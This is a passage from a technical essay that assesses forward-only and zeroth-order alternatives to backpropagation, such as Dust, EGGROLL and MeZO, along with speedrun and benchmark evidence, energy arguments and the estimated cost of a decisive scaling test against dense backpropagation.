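These losses are still high. An ordinary language model with a loss of 2.0 per token, at about four bytes per token, has a loss of 0.5 per byte. SOMA improved only slowly with more compute. Eight experts reached a loss of 1.71 with 700 GPU-hours, and 256 smaller experts of similar total size reached 1.68 with about 60 times as many. Chaubard and colleagues estimate that the whole study took 80,000 hours on RTX 5090 cards. That is about 8% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, although the chips differed and the study's models were thousands of times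 smaller.

### Noise at every token in Dust

In October 2026, Q Labs, a small research company, published *Dust* (Dahal, Mandal et al., 2026), which it calls the first zeroth-order method to compete with backpropagation at pretraining transformers. *Dust* adds separate noise to each token's activations, so a batch of several thousand tokens tests several thousand perturbations in one forward pass, without any copies of the weights. The researchers call this a virtual population.

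Each perturbation needs a reward that measures how much it helped. In a language model, noise on one token can change the predictions at all later positions, so Dust adds up the improvements in loss at the token itself and at later positions, with less weight on positions further away. If the weight halves with each position, noise that lowers the loss by 0.02 at its own token and by 0.01 at the next one earns a reward of 0.025.

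Dust multiplies each token's noise by its reward and averages the results over many samples to estimate the error signal at the layer's output. This replaces Dgrad, the product that carries error signals down through the network. Dust still performs Wgrad, which multiplies the error signal by the layer's input to get the weight gradient.

机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026) describes several ways Dust limits the interference that can occur between noise from different sources. The software perturbs different types of layer in separate passes and reuses the unperturbed results from earlier. For the output layer, it adds noise to the stored scores and recomputes only the loss, which takes little compute. Inside attention, where a change spreads to many tokens, it estimates the error signal at attention's output instead of using the loss directly. It then rewards each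 perturbation of the internal parts according to how the output moves relative to that signal.

The researchers trained transformers with 2 to 243 million parameters on up to 20 million tokens of web text. Larger populations gave better results, and in some settings Dust ended with a lower loss than backpropagation, though some of those lower losses come from fitted curves rather than completed runs. At most population sizes, the 243-million-parameter model did better than the one 120 times smaller. This is less surprising given the formula, because making a network 120 times larger by widening its layers increases the number of outputs per layer only about 11-fold, and a larger model can represent text better.

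Dust's gradient alignment rose with population size and held up in tests on models trained on up to 1 billion tokens. The longest training runs with Dust used only 20 million tokens, so the models tested beyond that point were presumably trained by backpropagation. The tests show that Dust's estimates stay usable on a better-trained model, but not that Dust could have trained it.

Dahal and colleagues also claim that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as a transformer version of EGGROLL, but those figures rest on extrapolation. In the direct comparison, EGGROLL with a population of 16,384 did worse than Dust with 64 samples, an advantage for Dust of at least 256 times in population size.

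### Objections to the comparison with backpropagation

Dust's losses are still high. Q Labs reports a loss of 4.167 after 10 million training tokens, which means a typical probability of about 1.5% for the correct next token, compared with 13.5% at a loss of 2.0. Early in training, models mostly learn which words are common and which tend to follow each other, and a crude estimate of the gradient may be enough for that. Matching backpropagation at this stage is therefore only weak evidence that the same estimate would be enough for what models learn later.

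Dust also needs more compute than backpropagation to get equal results on the same number of tokens. Backpropagation does the work of about three forward passes on each token, while Dust processes each token many times, once for every sample and type of layer. Dust's developers say its compute must fall by several orders of magnitude before it could replace backpropagation.

The choice of optimizer also matters, because the runs in which Dust matched backpropagation used plain gradient descent. According to 机器之心, an outside group called SOTAAZ Lab reproduced that result but found the difference between the methods small. When the lab gave backpropagation a better optimizer or let it go over the same text several times, backpropagation clearly did better and used far less compute. This weakens the argument that Dust could be worth the extra compute when text is scarce and compute is plentiful,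 because repeating the text with backpropagation is another way to spend extra compute on the same data.

### Ten days of the Noise speedrun

Q Labs then opened a public contest on this problem, described in *Noise* (2026). Entrants train a fixed model of 37.7 million parameters on a fixed set of 10 million tokens, which they may go through at most once. They may choose the learning algorithm but may not use forward- or reverse-mode automatic differentiation or a hand-written backward pass. One track is for the lowest validation loss, and the other is for the shortest time to a loss of 4.2.

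The baseline, Dust with AdamW (a common version of Adam), reached a loss of 4.167 after 1.76 hours. Backpropagation with Adam reaches 3.769 on the same task. Under Kaplan's law, closing that gap would take about seven times the compute, though the law is only a rough guide for a run this short.

Within ten days, contributors cut the time to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds, about 4,000-fold. The best loss fell to 3.676, lower than backpropagation with Adam achieved, but backpropagation with the winning entry's optimizer still did better. Part of the improvement therefore came from the optimizer, which would help any method that supplies a gradient.

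The speedup looks less extreme with backpropagation as the baseline. By the formula C = 6ND, one backpropagation pass over the 10 million tokens takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly seven seconds on an H100 running at a third of its peak. By that estimate, the original Dust run took about 900 times as long as backpropagation would have, and the contest removed most of the difference. One contributor also divided the work among several GPUs, so some of the speedup may come from extra hardware rather than less arithmetic.

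Q Labs wrote that most records refine earlier ones and are specific to this setting, and that scaling will take more fundamental changes. It announced that both tracks would move from 10 to 30 million training tokens, but all the records described above used 10 million. Even 30 million is less than one token per weight, while the Chinchilla study recommended 20.

### Whether the winning probes are still a search

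Dahal and colleagues present Dust as a step towards replacing backpropagation with brute-force search. They appeal to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which use more compute tend to work best in the long run. On this view, differentiability helps while compute is scarce, but limits which networks people can train once compute is plentiful.

The entry behind the biggest jump in both tracks had less randomness than Dust. It replaced the random noise with a full cycle of Hadamard directions, the same patterns of +1 and −1 that 4-bit training uses to spread out large values. For four outputs, they are

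(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

These directions are at right angles, so the errors cancel exactly. The two directions in the first example, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are the smallest such cycle, and averaging their estimates gave the true gradient. With as many probes as there are outputs, random directions would reach an alignment of about 0.71 with the true gradient. Q Labs describes the entry as measuring every neuron's credit at every token without a population.

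If the probes are small, a full cycle calculates the error signal at the place where the software applies it, so more probes add nothing. Another contributor's method measures the error signal once at the top of the network and gives it to every block below. This works approximately because a transformer adds each block's output to a running total, so a change low in the network partly reaches the top unaltered. Unlike backpropagation, the method does not account for how the blocks in between respond to that change. It resembles direct feedback alignment, but copies the error instead of randomly projecting it.

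The winning methods seem to be approximate ways to compute the gradient, and their gains came from using knowledge of the network's structure. Singhal and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2023. Their most accurate guess passed a random signal backward through one layer, and passing the signal through every layer would be backpropagation with a random error at the output.

Pure evolution strategies may also turn into gradient estimation as models grow. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proved that the noise must shrink as the number of weights rises for training to stay stable, and that this makes the update converge to the ordinary gradient. The strategies would then no longer be able to find solutions that gradient descent misses.

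Like a search, the probes need only loss values, so in principle they can handle a component that has no derivative, which backpropagation cannot pass through. The speedrun does not test this, because its model is an ordinary transformer.

### Fine-tuning with two forward passes

Forward-only methods have attracted the most practical interest in fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for a particular task. Their main advantage is that they need less memory. *FZOO* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model with Adam takes 633 GB of memory, more than ten times as much as running it.

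*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, which estimates the gradient by shifting the weights one way, then the opposite way, and measuring the loss each time. It changes the weights in place, so it needs no more memory than inference. According to *FZOO*, it usually takes tens of times as many steps as methods that use exact gradients.

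The comparison with Adam leaves out activation checkpointing, which recomputes activations instead of storing them. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) included it in *Memory Savings at What Cost*, which compares 16 ways of obtaining gradients on seven text and image tasks, with models of 110 million to 13 billion parameters. By default, they froze the original weights of the larger models and trained only very small added matrices, which should favour random directions because it keeps d low.

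At comparable memory use, checkpointed backpropagation was 4.5–31.1% more accurate than the forward-mode and zeroth-order methods, converged 21.4–34.8% faster, and needed 3.2 to 3.8 times fewer computations. Unlike backpropagation, the forward-only methods also require a choice between running several perturbations at once, which takes more memory, and running them one after another, which takes more time. Averaging over more batches or choosing directions from earlier gradients raised their accuracy by 7.5–14.0%, but not enough to match backpropagation. Panchal and colleagues conclude that using zeroth-order methods on differentiable language models is misguided.

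The case is different when the training signal has no derivative, as when a model writes a solution to a mathematics problem and the only feedback is whether the answer is right. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which also estimates its gradient from noisy rewards. EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, on reasoning tasks.

Kaya and Hashemi have since halved the number of runs EGGROLL needs per direction. EGGROLL normally tests each direction with both signs, so that anything the two runs share, such as the difficulty of the problems, cancels out. Their version, LOO-ROLL, tests one sign and subtracts the average score of the other members of the population. Given the same time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none. On school mathematics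 problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.1 percentage points higher with LOO-ROLL than with EGGROLL. These results measure improvement over EGGROLL in post-training and have no bearing on pretraining.

### Energy and the reasons to continue

None of these methods yet saves energy, because on a GPU they do more arithmetic than backpropagation and produce at best a similar model. The memory they save can let a model fit on a smaller machine, but checkpointing does much the same with less computation.

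Advocates of forward-only training have aims other than reducing compute. Q Labs wants better learning from limited data and expects compute to keep getting cheaper. 杨 (2026) notes in *抛弃反向传播也能预训练大模型，Q Labs 发布 Dust 零阶优化算法* that forward-only training could also allow networks that backpropagation handles badly, such as models that run external programs in a loop. Sarkar and colleagues point out that evolution strategies can train a model in the same low-precision numbers it will run in, and that machines need to exchange only scores, not gradients. These are reasons to accept using more compute, though exchanging only scores could reduce communication in very large clusters.

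Estimating the gradient from forward passes could save energy only on different hardware. Optical and analog chips could run the forward pass with very little energy, but Qin and Huang explain that a backward pass requires either physically sending signals through the chip in reverse or having an accurate digital model of it. A method that only perturbs the network and measures the effect needs neither.

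Suppose such a chip's forward pass uses a hundredth of a GPU's energy, as projections for optical inference suggest. It could then run roughly 300 forward passes for the energy of one backpropagation update on a GPU. That is enough to test 150 directions in weight space with both signs, which for a model of 37.7 million weights would give an alignment of 0.002 with the true gradient. Perturbing activations would work better. With 30 layers of 1,000 outputs and ten probes for each layer, the ideal alignment for one token would be about 0.1, and averaging over tokens would raise it. However, the chip would also need to add controlled noise inside the network and read out each layer's input, which could use up much of the energy saved.

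## What would show that a method holds at scale

Mono-Forward beat backpropagation on CIFAR-10, PotentialEP matched it on small generated images, and Dust matched it on up to 20 million tokens of text when Dust and backpropagation both used plain gradient descent. All of these results come from small models, so a claim about frontier scale needs more evidence.

A method holds at scale if it reaches the loss of a well-tuned dense baseline with less energy, and keeps doing so as the model and the token horizon (the number of tokens in one run) grow. Testing this takes paired runs of the method and the baseline at several sizes, since one pair shows the saving at only one size. Because the saving can change with scale, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* writes it as a function, f(C), where C is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss and C/f(C) is what the new method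 needs. A published saving is usually the value of f at a single value of C.

### Loss curves that cross

Suppose a baseline's loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. Method A starts with a lower loss but has an exponent of 0.04, and method B starts with a higher loss but has an exponent of 0.06. A compute multiplier below 1 means that the method needs more compute than the baseline to reach the same loss:

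| Compute (arbitrary units) | Baseline loss | Loss of A | Multiplier of A | Loss of B | Multiplier of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.6 | 4.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.16 | 1.1 | 3.26 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.63 | 0.36 | 2.47 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 0.11 | 1.88 | 3.0 |

At a million units, method A needs nearly nine times as much compute as the baseline, while method B needs a third as much. Tests that stopped at 100 units would show the opposite, because A uses less compute than the baseline only below about 170 units, and B only above about 1,400.

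The transformer behaved somewhat like B. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared small transformers with LSTMs, the architecture they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At 2017 budgets it needed about 77 times as much. The study extrapolates the transformer's advantage to 352-fold at 2023 budgets, but this figure is much less certain because the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters.

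Most improvements don't change the slope of the scaling curve. The same study found nearly identical exponents for transformers with and without the refinements made since 2017, and no sign that Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent depends on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted formulas to published results and found that changes in the exponents had contributed little to progress. These findings are reassuring for a new optimizer, but they are little evidence about replacements for backpropagation, because the methods studied all get their gradient from it.

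The most direct evidence on whether a method holds at scale comes from *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022). Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues trained language models of 57 to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with backpropagation and with direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each layer through a fixed random matrix. The fitted exponent for how loss falls with compute was 0.071 for backpropagation and 0.040 for direct feedback alignment. At those rates, direct feedback alignment needs about 60 times more compute to match the improvement backpropagation gets from 10 times more.

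The comparison favored direct feedback alignment. The researchers tuned both methods separately and ignored the computation for the backward pass that direct feedback alignment still needs inside each transformer block. Even so, backpropagation performed better at every size. All four researchers had ties to LightOn, which makes the optical unit for random projections, so they had a commercial reason to hope for the opposite result.

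*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) collects the largest published result for each family of alternatives and similarly concludes that methods that stay close to the true gradient scale furthest, while strictly local rules scale much less well. For predictive coding, it cites a result that matched backpropagation on small images but took about 100 times the compute. Its table lists no full ImageNet result for that family. Kerjan and colleagues report one for a network with predictive coding's energy function, but they trained it with equilibrium propagation, and the more accurate of their two versions took 12 times as long as backpropagation.

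### MLPerf Training

Public benchmarks fix a target and let anyone compete, so they are an obvious place to look for a method that beats dense backpropagation. Among them, MLPerf Training has the largest models. Entrants train a given model to a set accuracy, and the score is the time this takes. In June 2026 MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, added two tests, one of them based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (MLCommons, 2026). MLPerf already includes two kinds of saving, since both new tests use mixtures of experts and entrants submitted several FP4 recipes.

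The tests are short, however. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported that 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin GPUs finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes, or about 71 GPU-hours. Even if every GPU had averaged 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times an H100's 16-bit peak, the test would have taken less than a thousandth of the operations in DeepSeek's actual training run. MLCommons describes one of the smaller tests as a "representative sliver of end-to-end training". Tests this short can't reveal problems that build up over trillions of tokens, or late reversals like those among 4-bit recipes.

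MLPerf also has an optional energy measurement, but few results are available to compare. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, only Lenovo submitted one in an earlier round. The article's figure of 6.11 gigajoules (1,698 kilowatt-hours) for fine-tuning a language model on two GPUs is probably about a thousand times too high. Two GPUs drawing a kilowatt each would take about five weeks to use that much energy, and this test normally takes minutes to hours. Measuring the energy is feasible, though. Firmus' *Global leadership* describes how the company metered each server at the power shelves of its racks for an MLPerf entry, which MLCommons reviewed.

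MLCommons' announcement mentions no entry that trained a model without backpropagation. The closed division requires entrants to use the reference model and training method, so such an entry would have to go into the open division.

### AlgoPerf and the speedruns

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, suits a new learning rule better because it fixes the hardware and models and lets entrants change only the training algorithm. It also limits tuning. In one of its two rulesets, each entry gets five attempts at choosing its settings for a task, and the organisers repeat the whole procedure five times. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. The winner, based on the Distributed Shampoo optimizer, trained about 28% faster on average than a tuned variant of Adam.

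All 18 submissions were optimizers that use ordinary gradients. The rules seem to allow other methods, since an entry is mainly a function that updates the weights, but the targets are hard to reach. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists eight tasks, including speech recognition, translation and ImageNet, where ResNet-50 must reach 22.6% error. Kerjan and colleagues' equilibrium propagation reached 33.8%, but backpropagation reached only 32.4% on the same network, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rule would miss the target on a better network. The suite has no large language model, runs on eight older V100 GPUs, and scores time instead of energy.

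Speedruns are informal races on a fixed task. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors train a model to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight H100s as fast as they can. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Shallow and moderate changes account for most of the speedup. But one early record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used for very large models such as Kimi K2, so a speedrun can produce a method that scales.

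A speed record can also reward a method that might not hold at scale. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. Idle CPUs built a lookup table of which tokens follow which sequences in 37 billion tokens of text, and the model received the most common continuations as hints. Most of the gain came from short stock phrases and other regular text, which a large model probably learns without help. METR similarly warns that what matters in training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs from what matters above 100 billion.

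Brunborg lists every record since January 2025, and none drops backpropagation, though some use lower precision. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists an 8-bit output layer among the techniques in use by mid-2025, and later records used FP8 for more of the network. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest limited the model and its code to 16 MB and training to ten minutes. It drew more than 2,000 submissions, and OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* does not present any of the submissions it highlights as an alternative to backpropagation.

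| Benchmark | Largest model | Score | Entry without backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training | 671 billion parameters | time to a set accuracy, energy optional | none announced |
| AlgoPerf | eight small models | time to a set accuracy, with limited tuning | none of 18 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | about 124 million parameters | time to a set loss | none since January 2025 |
| Parameter Golf | 16 MB | lowest loss after ten minutes | none highlighted |
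| Noise | 37.7 million parameters | time to a set loss, or lowest loss | all, by rule |

The absence of entries is weak evidence by itself, because people enter contests they expect to do well in. But Parameter Golf had a separate track for experimental ideas and more than a thousand participants, most of whom used AI coding agents. A learning rule that worked at this size with less compute would have been a strong entry.

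### The moving baseline

Dense backpropagation is also getting cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Karpathy can now train a better model in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73, a roughly 2.5-fold fall in cost per year. Better hardware explains part of the fall. METR cites two estimates of the gain in arithmetic efficiency alone, both about 1.6 to 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, ordinary training would catch up with a method that needs half the compute of today's baseline in about a year and a half.

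Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a recent example. For the first 20–40% of training, the model reads text in bags of neighbouring tokens. With bags of four, it averages the internal representations of four tokens into one position and predicts which four tokens come next, ignoring their order. Each update covers four times as much text for about the same arithmetic. The model trains normally for the rest of the run and ends up with the same architecture as an ordinary one.

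| Model | Training | Tokens | GPU-hours (B200) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | ordinary | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 |
| 3 billion parameters | superposition | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
| 3 billion parameters | ordinary | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 |
| 10 billion parameters, 1 billion active | ordinary | 1.05 trillion | 12,311 | 2.252 |
| 10 billion parameters, 1 billion active | superposition | 2 trillion | 4,768 | 2.236 |

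At about equal loss, the speedup is 1.8-fold for the smaller model and 2.6-fold for the larger one, roughly in line with the claimed two to three times. The larger model also scored 0.4 to 1.6 points higher on four benchmarks. However, the method uses up text faster and does worse than ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Nous Research ran the larger comparison only once and says that predicting the best settings for a frontier run would take a proper scaling study.

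All of these runs use backpropagation, so a competing method has to use fewer than 4,768 GPU-hours, not 12,311. It could probably use superposition too, since that changes the data and the loss but not the learning rule. But combined savings are often smaller than the product of the separate savings. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, several improvements that should have multiplied to 21.7-fold gave 7.9-fold together. A method's saving over a plain baseline may therefore shrink once both include the latest improvements.

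Tuning the baseline well takes a lot of compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent about 14,000 GPU-hours on some 10,000 runs of a version of the speedrun that counts updates instead of time. They cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 updates to 2,930. Few proposals for new learning rules come with a backpropagation baseline tuned this extensively.

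### Can any rival save energy on a digital chip?

A simple argument says that no alternative to backpropagation can save energy on digital chips:

- Backpropagation gives the exact gradient for about the work of three forward passes.
- Every rival either gives a less accurate gradient or does at least as much work.
- A less accurate gradient needs extra updates, which cost more than the rival saves on each one.
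- On a digital chip, more arithmetic means more energy.

The first premise limits how much a rival can gain. Dropping the backward pass saves at most two thirds of the arithmetic, and under Kaplan's law a loss gap of 5.6% cancels that saving. A rule that avoids only Dgrad saves one third, which a gap of 2.0% cancels. Under the Chinchilla law at a loss of 2.0, gaps of 2.9% and 1.0% cancel the same savings. In the transformers that Wu, Liu and Chen trained with a separate loss at each layer, the gap had reached 12.2% at 124 million parameters.

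The claims about accuracy come from experiments and have not been proved. Training in 4-bit precision is a counterexample to the claim that a less accurate gradient never lowers the cost of training, because rounding makes the gradient less accurate but the run still costs less. Even an exact gradient is exact only for the current batch, a small sample of the text, so an error much smaller than the sampling noise does little harm.

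Whether an approximate update saves computation depends on how large its error is. If an update makes progress in proportion to the square of its gradient alignment, a rule that uses two thirds of backpropagation's computation needs an alignment of about 0.82 to make as much progress per unit of computation, and one that uses a third needs about 0.58. In Hao and colleagues' small network, feedback alignment averaged 0.48 and direct feedback alignment 0.19. These thresholds assume that the errors are random, and errors that always point the same way can add up and do more damage.

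Energy use depends less on arithmetic than the argument assumes. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the energy used in their training runs depended mainly on data movement and how well it overlapped with computation. The fastest setup was not always the most energy-efficient. Moving the optimizer's work to the CPU while the GPU kept computing cut energy use by 9–14% with about the same running time.

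Rules that discard activations early could therefore benefit from less memory traffic, but probably not by much. Training the largest model of Ferbach and colleagues involves storing about 1.1 MB of activations per token, which are written to memory once and read back once. At roughly 50 picojoules per byte, a plausible figure for GPU memory, that takes about 0.1 millijoules. An H100 running at its rated 700 watts uses about 30 millijoules per token on this model, so avoiding the storage would save well under 1% of the energy, unless the activations have to be sent to other chips. Backpropagation can also use the techniques that Ahmed and colleagues tested, since they tested them with backpropagation.

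A rule that lets all layers update at once could keep chips busier. Filipovich and colleagues point out that the best large training runs already reach about half of peak speed, so removing all the waiting could at most double throughput. Even when they assumed that direct feedback alignment achieved this doubling as well as its arithmetic saving, it still did worse than backpropagation at every size. Many clusters run well below half of peak, but often for reasons unrelated to the backward pass, such as the debugging option that Pedersen and colleagues found.

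The argument doesn't apply where no gradient exists, such as when a model's only feedback is whether its answer is right. But to save energy in pretraining, a network without derivatives would have to predict text as well as a differentiable network that takes more energy to train, and none of the experiments so far has tested that.

The argument also doesn't cover analog and optical chips, but the direct feedback alignment results help show what those chips would have to do. In the most favourable case that Filipovich and colleagues considered, they counted only the forward pass, as if a separate device did the rest of the work, and the method still wasn't worth using. A device that handles only the backward pass can cut the GPU's arithmetic by at most a factor of three, so larger savings require it to run the forward pass too.

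On GPUs, the conclusion fits every replacement for backpropagation tested so far on language models. It is based on measured gradient quality, so it could change if someone found an approximation that took little compute and kept an alignment near 0.9 in deep networks.

### The hardware lottery

In 2020 Sara Hooker used the name "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Deep learning is an example. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep networks took over image recognition only after 2012, when they ran on GPUs, chips first developed for video games. GPUs are good at dense matrix products, which make up most of the computation in backpropagation, and years of investment then made them better at it. On this view, a learning rule that loses on a GPU today might have won on a chip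 designed for it.

Much algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed such algorithms because compute was growing. If so, past progress partly reflects which algorithms researchers chose to look for. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that methods that improve faster with scale can look unremarkable in small tests, so people without large budgets may never discover them. It also warns that the result of a comparison can depend on tuning. Researchers long considered plain gradient descent inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings.

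The hardware lottery better explains why sparse weights do worse than dense ones, since they need fewer operations but run slowly on GPUs, than why most learning rules without backpropagation do worse. Most of those rules need more operations than backpropagation. Centred equilibrium propagation, for example, takes about 43 matrix products per layer where backpropagation takes three, and a faster digital chip would speed up both.

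Chipmakers also change their hardware when a method is good enough. NVIDIA added 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic to its chips. Developers adopted mixtures of experts even though the design that Sarkar, Tang and Zha selected would run at only 12.4% of peak speed, so a large enough advantage can evidently outweigh a poor fit with the hardware. Defenders of the lottery argument can reply that developers could demonstrate the benefits of these methods on existing GPUs, but they can't demonstrate an energy saving from a learning rule for analog circuits until someone builds the circuit.

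### A decisive test and its cost

A decisive test would train models at several sizes with both the new method and dense backpropagation, and measure the electricity each whole system uses to reach the same loss. Both methods would get the same tuning budget, as in AlgoPerf, and the same recent improvements, such as Muon and superposition. At least one run should use many tokens per parameter, because frontier models train on far more than the 20 that the Chinchilla study recommended. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, trained on about 360 tokens per active parameter.

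Nous Research's ordinary 3-billion-parameter run took 622 GPU-hours for 105 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour. Karpathy's figures work out at $3 per GPU-hour. Assuming the rival takes as long per run as the baseline, a reasonable plan would cost:

| Model and tokens | Runs per method | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours, both methods | Cost, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
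| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 100 | 40 | 7,900 | $24,000 |
| 3 billion, 60 billion | 30 | 355 | 21,300 | $64,000 |
| 3 billion, 3 trillion | 1 | 17,800 | 35,500 | $107,000 |
| 10 billion, 200 billion | 10 | 3,950 | 78,900 | $237,000 |
| 30 billion, 600 billion | 2 | 35,500 | 142,100 | $426,000 |
| 100 billion, 2 trillion | 1 | 394,700 | 789,500 | $2,370,000 |
| Total | | | 1,075,200 | $3,230,000 |

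The total is about as many GPU-hours as pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took. The dollar figure is probably low, because Karpathy's price is for H100s and newer B200s cost more to rent.

The plan covers a 10,000-fold range of compute, so even a small difference between the two exponents would be detectable. A difference of 0.001 would shift the relative loss by 0.9% across the range, whereas repeats of the same recipe in Agrusa and colleagues' experiments differed by at most 0.06%. Unequal tuning would probably cause more error than noise.

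The trend across model sizes matters more than the result at any one size. Suppose dense backpropagation needed 1.5 times as much energy as the rival method at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 times as much at 100 billion. The rival would have used less energy at every size tested, but if the trend continued, its advantage would disappear at about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, which is within the range of current frontier runs.

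Ruling a method out is much cheaper than confirming it. The tests in the first two rows of the table cost under $90,000, and there is little reason to continue with a method that falls further behind backpropagation between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Most of the learning rules without backpropagation would probably be ruled out there or earlier, since Filipovich and colleagues saw the gap widen below 509 million parameters.

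This plan is not enough to confirm that a method works at frontier scale. The comparison needs two runs, each costing about $10 million at the same rates, even at 10²⁵ operations, the bottom of NVIDIA's frontier range. Large developers can afford that, but they have an incentive to keep a successful method secret. NVIDIA tested the 4-bit training of Ultra with short branches instead of a second full run.

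GPU simulations can test whether a learning rule for analog hardware keeps its accuracy as models grow. At the 12-fold slowdown of centred equilibrium propagation, simulating one 30-billion-parameter run would take about 426,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.3 million, and the slowdown grows with depth. Measuring the energy saving would still require a complete machine, including its converters and memory, with its power metered at the wall during training.
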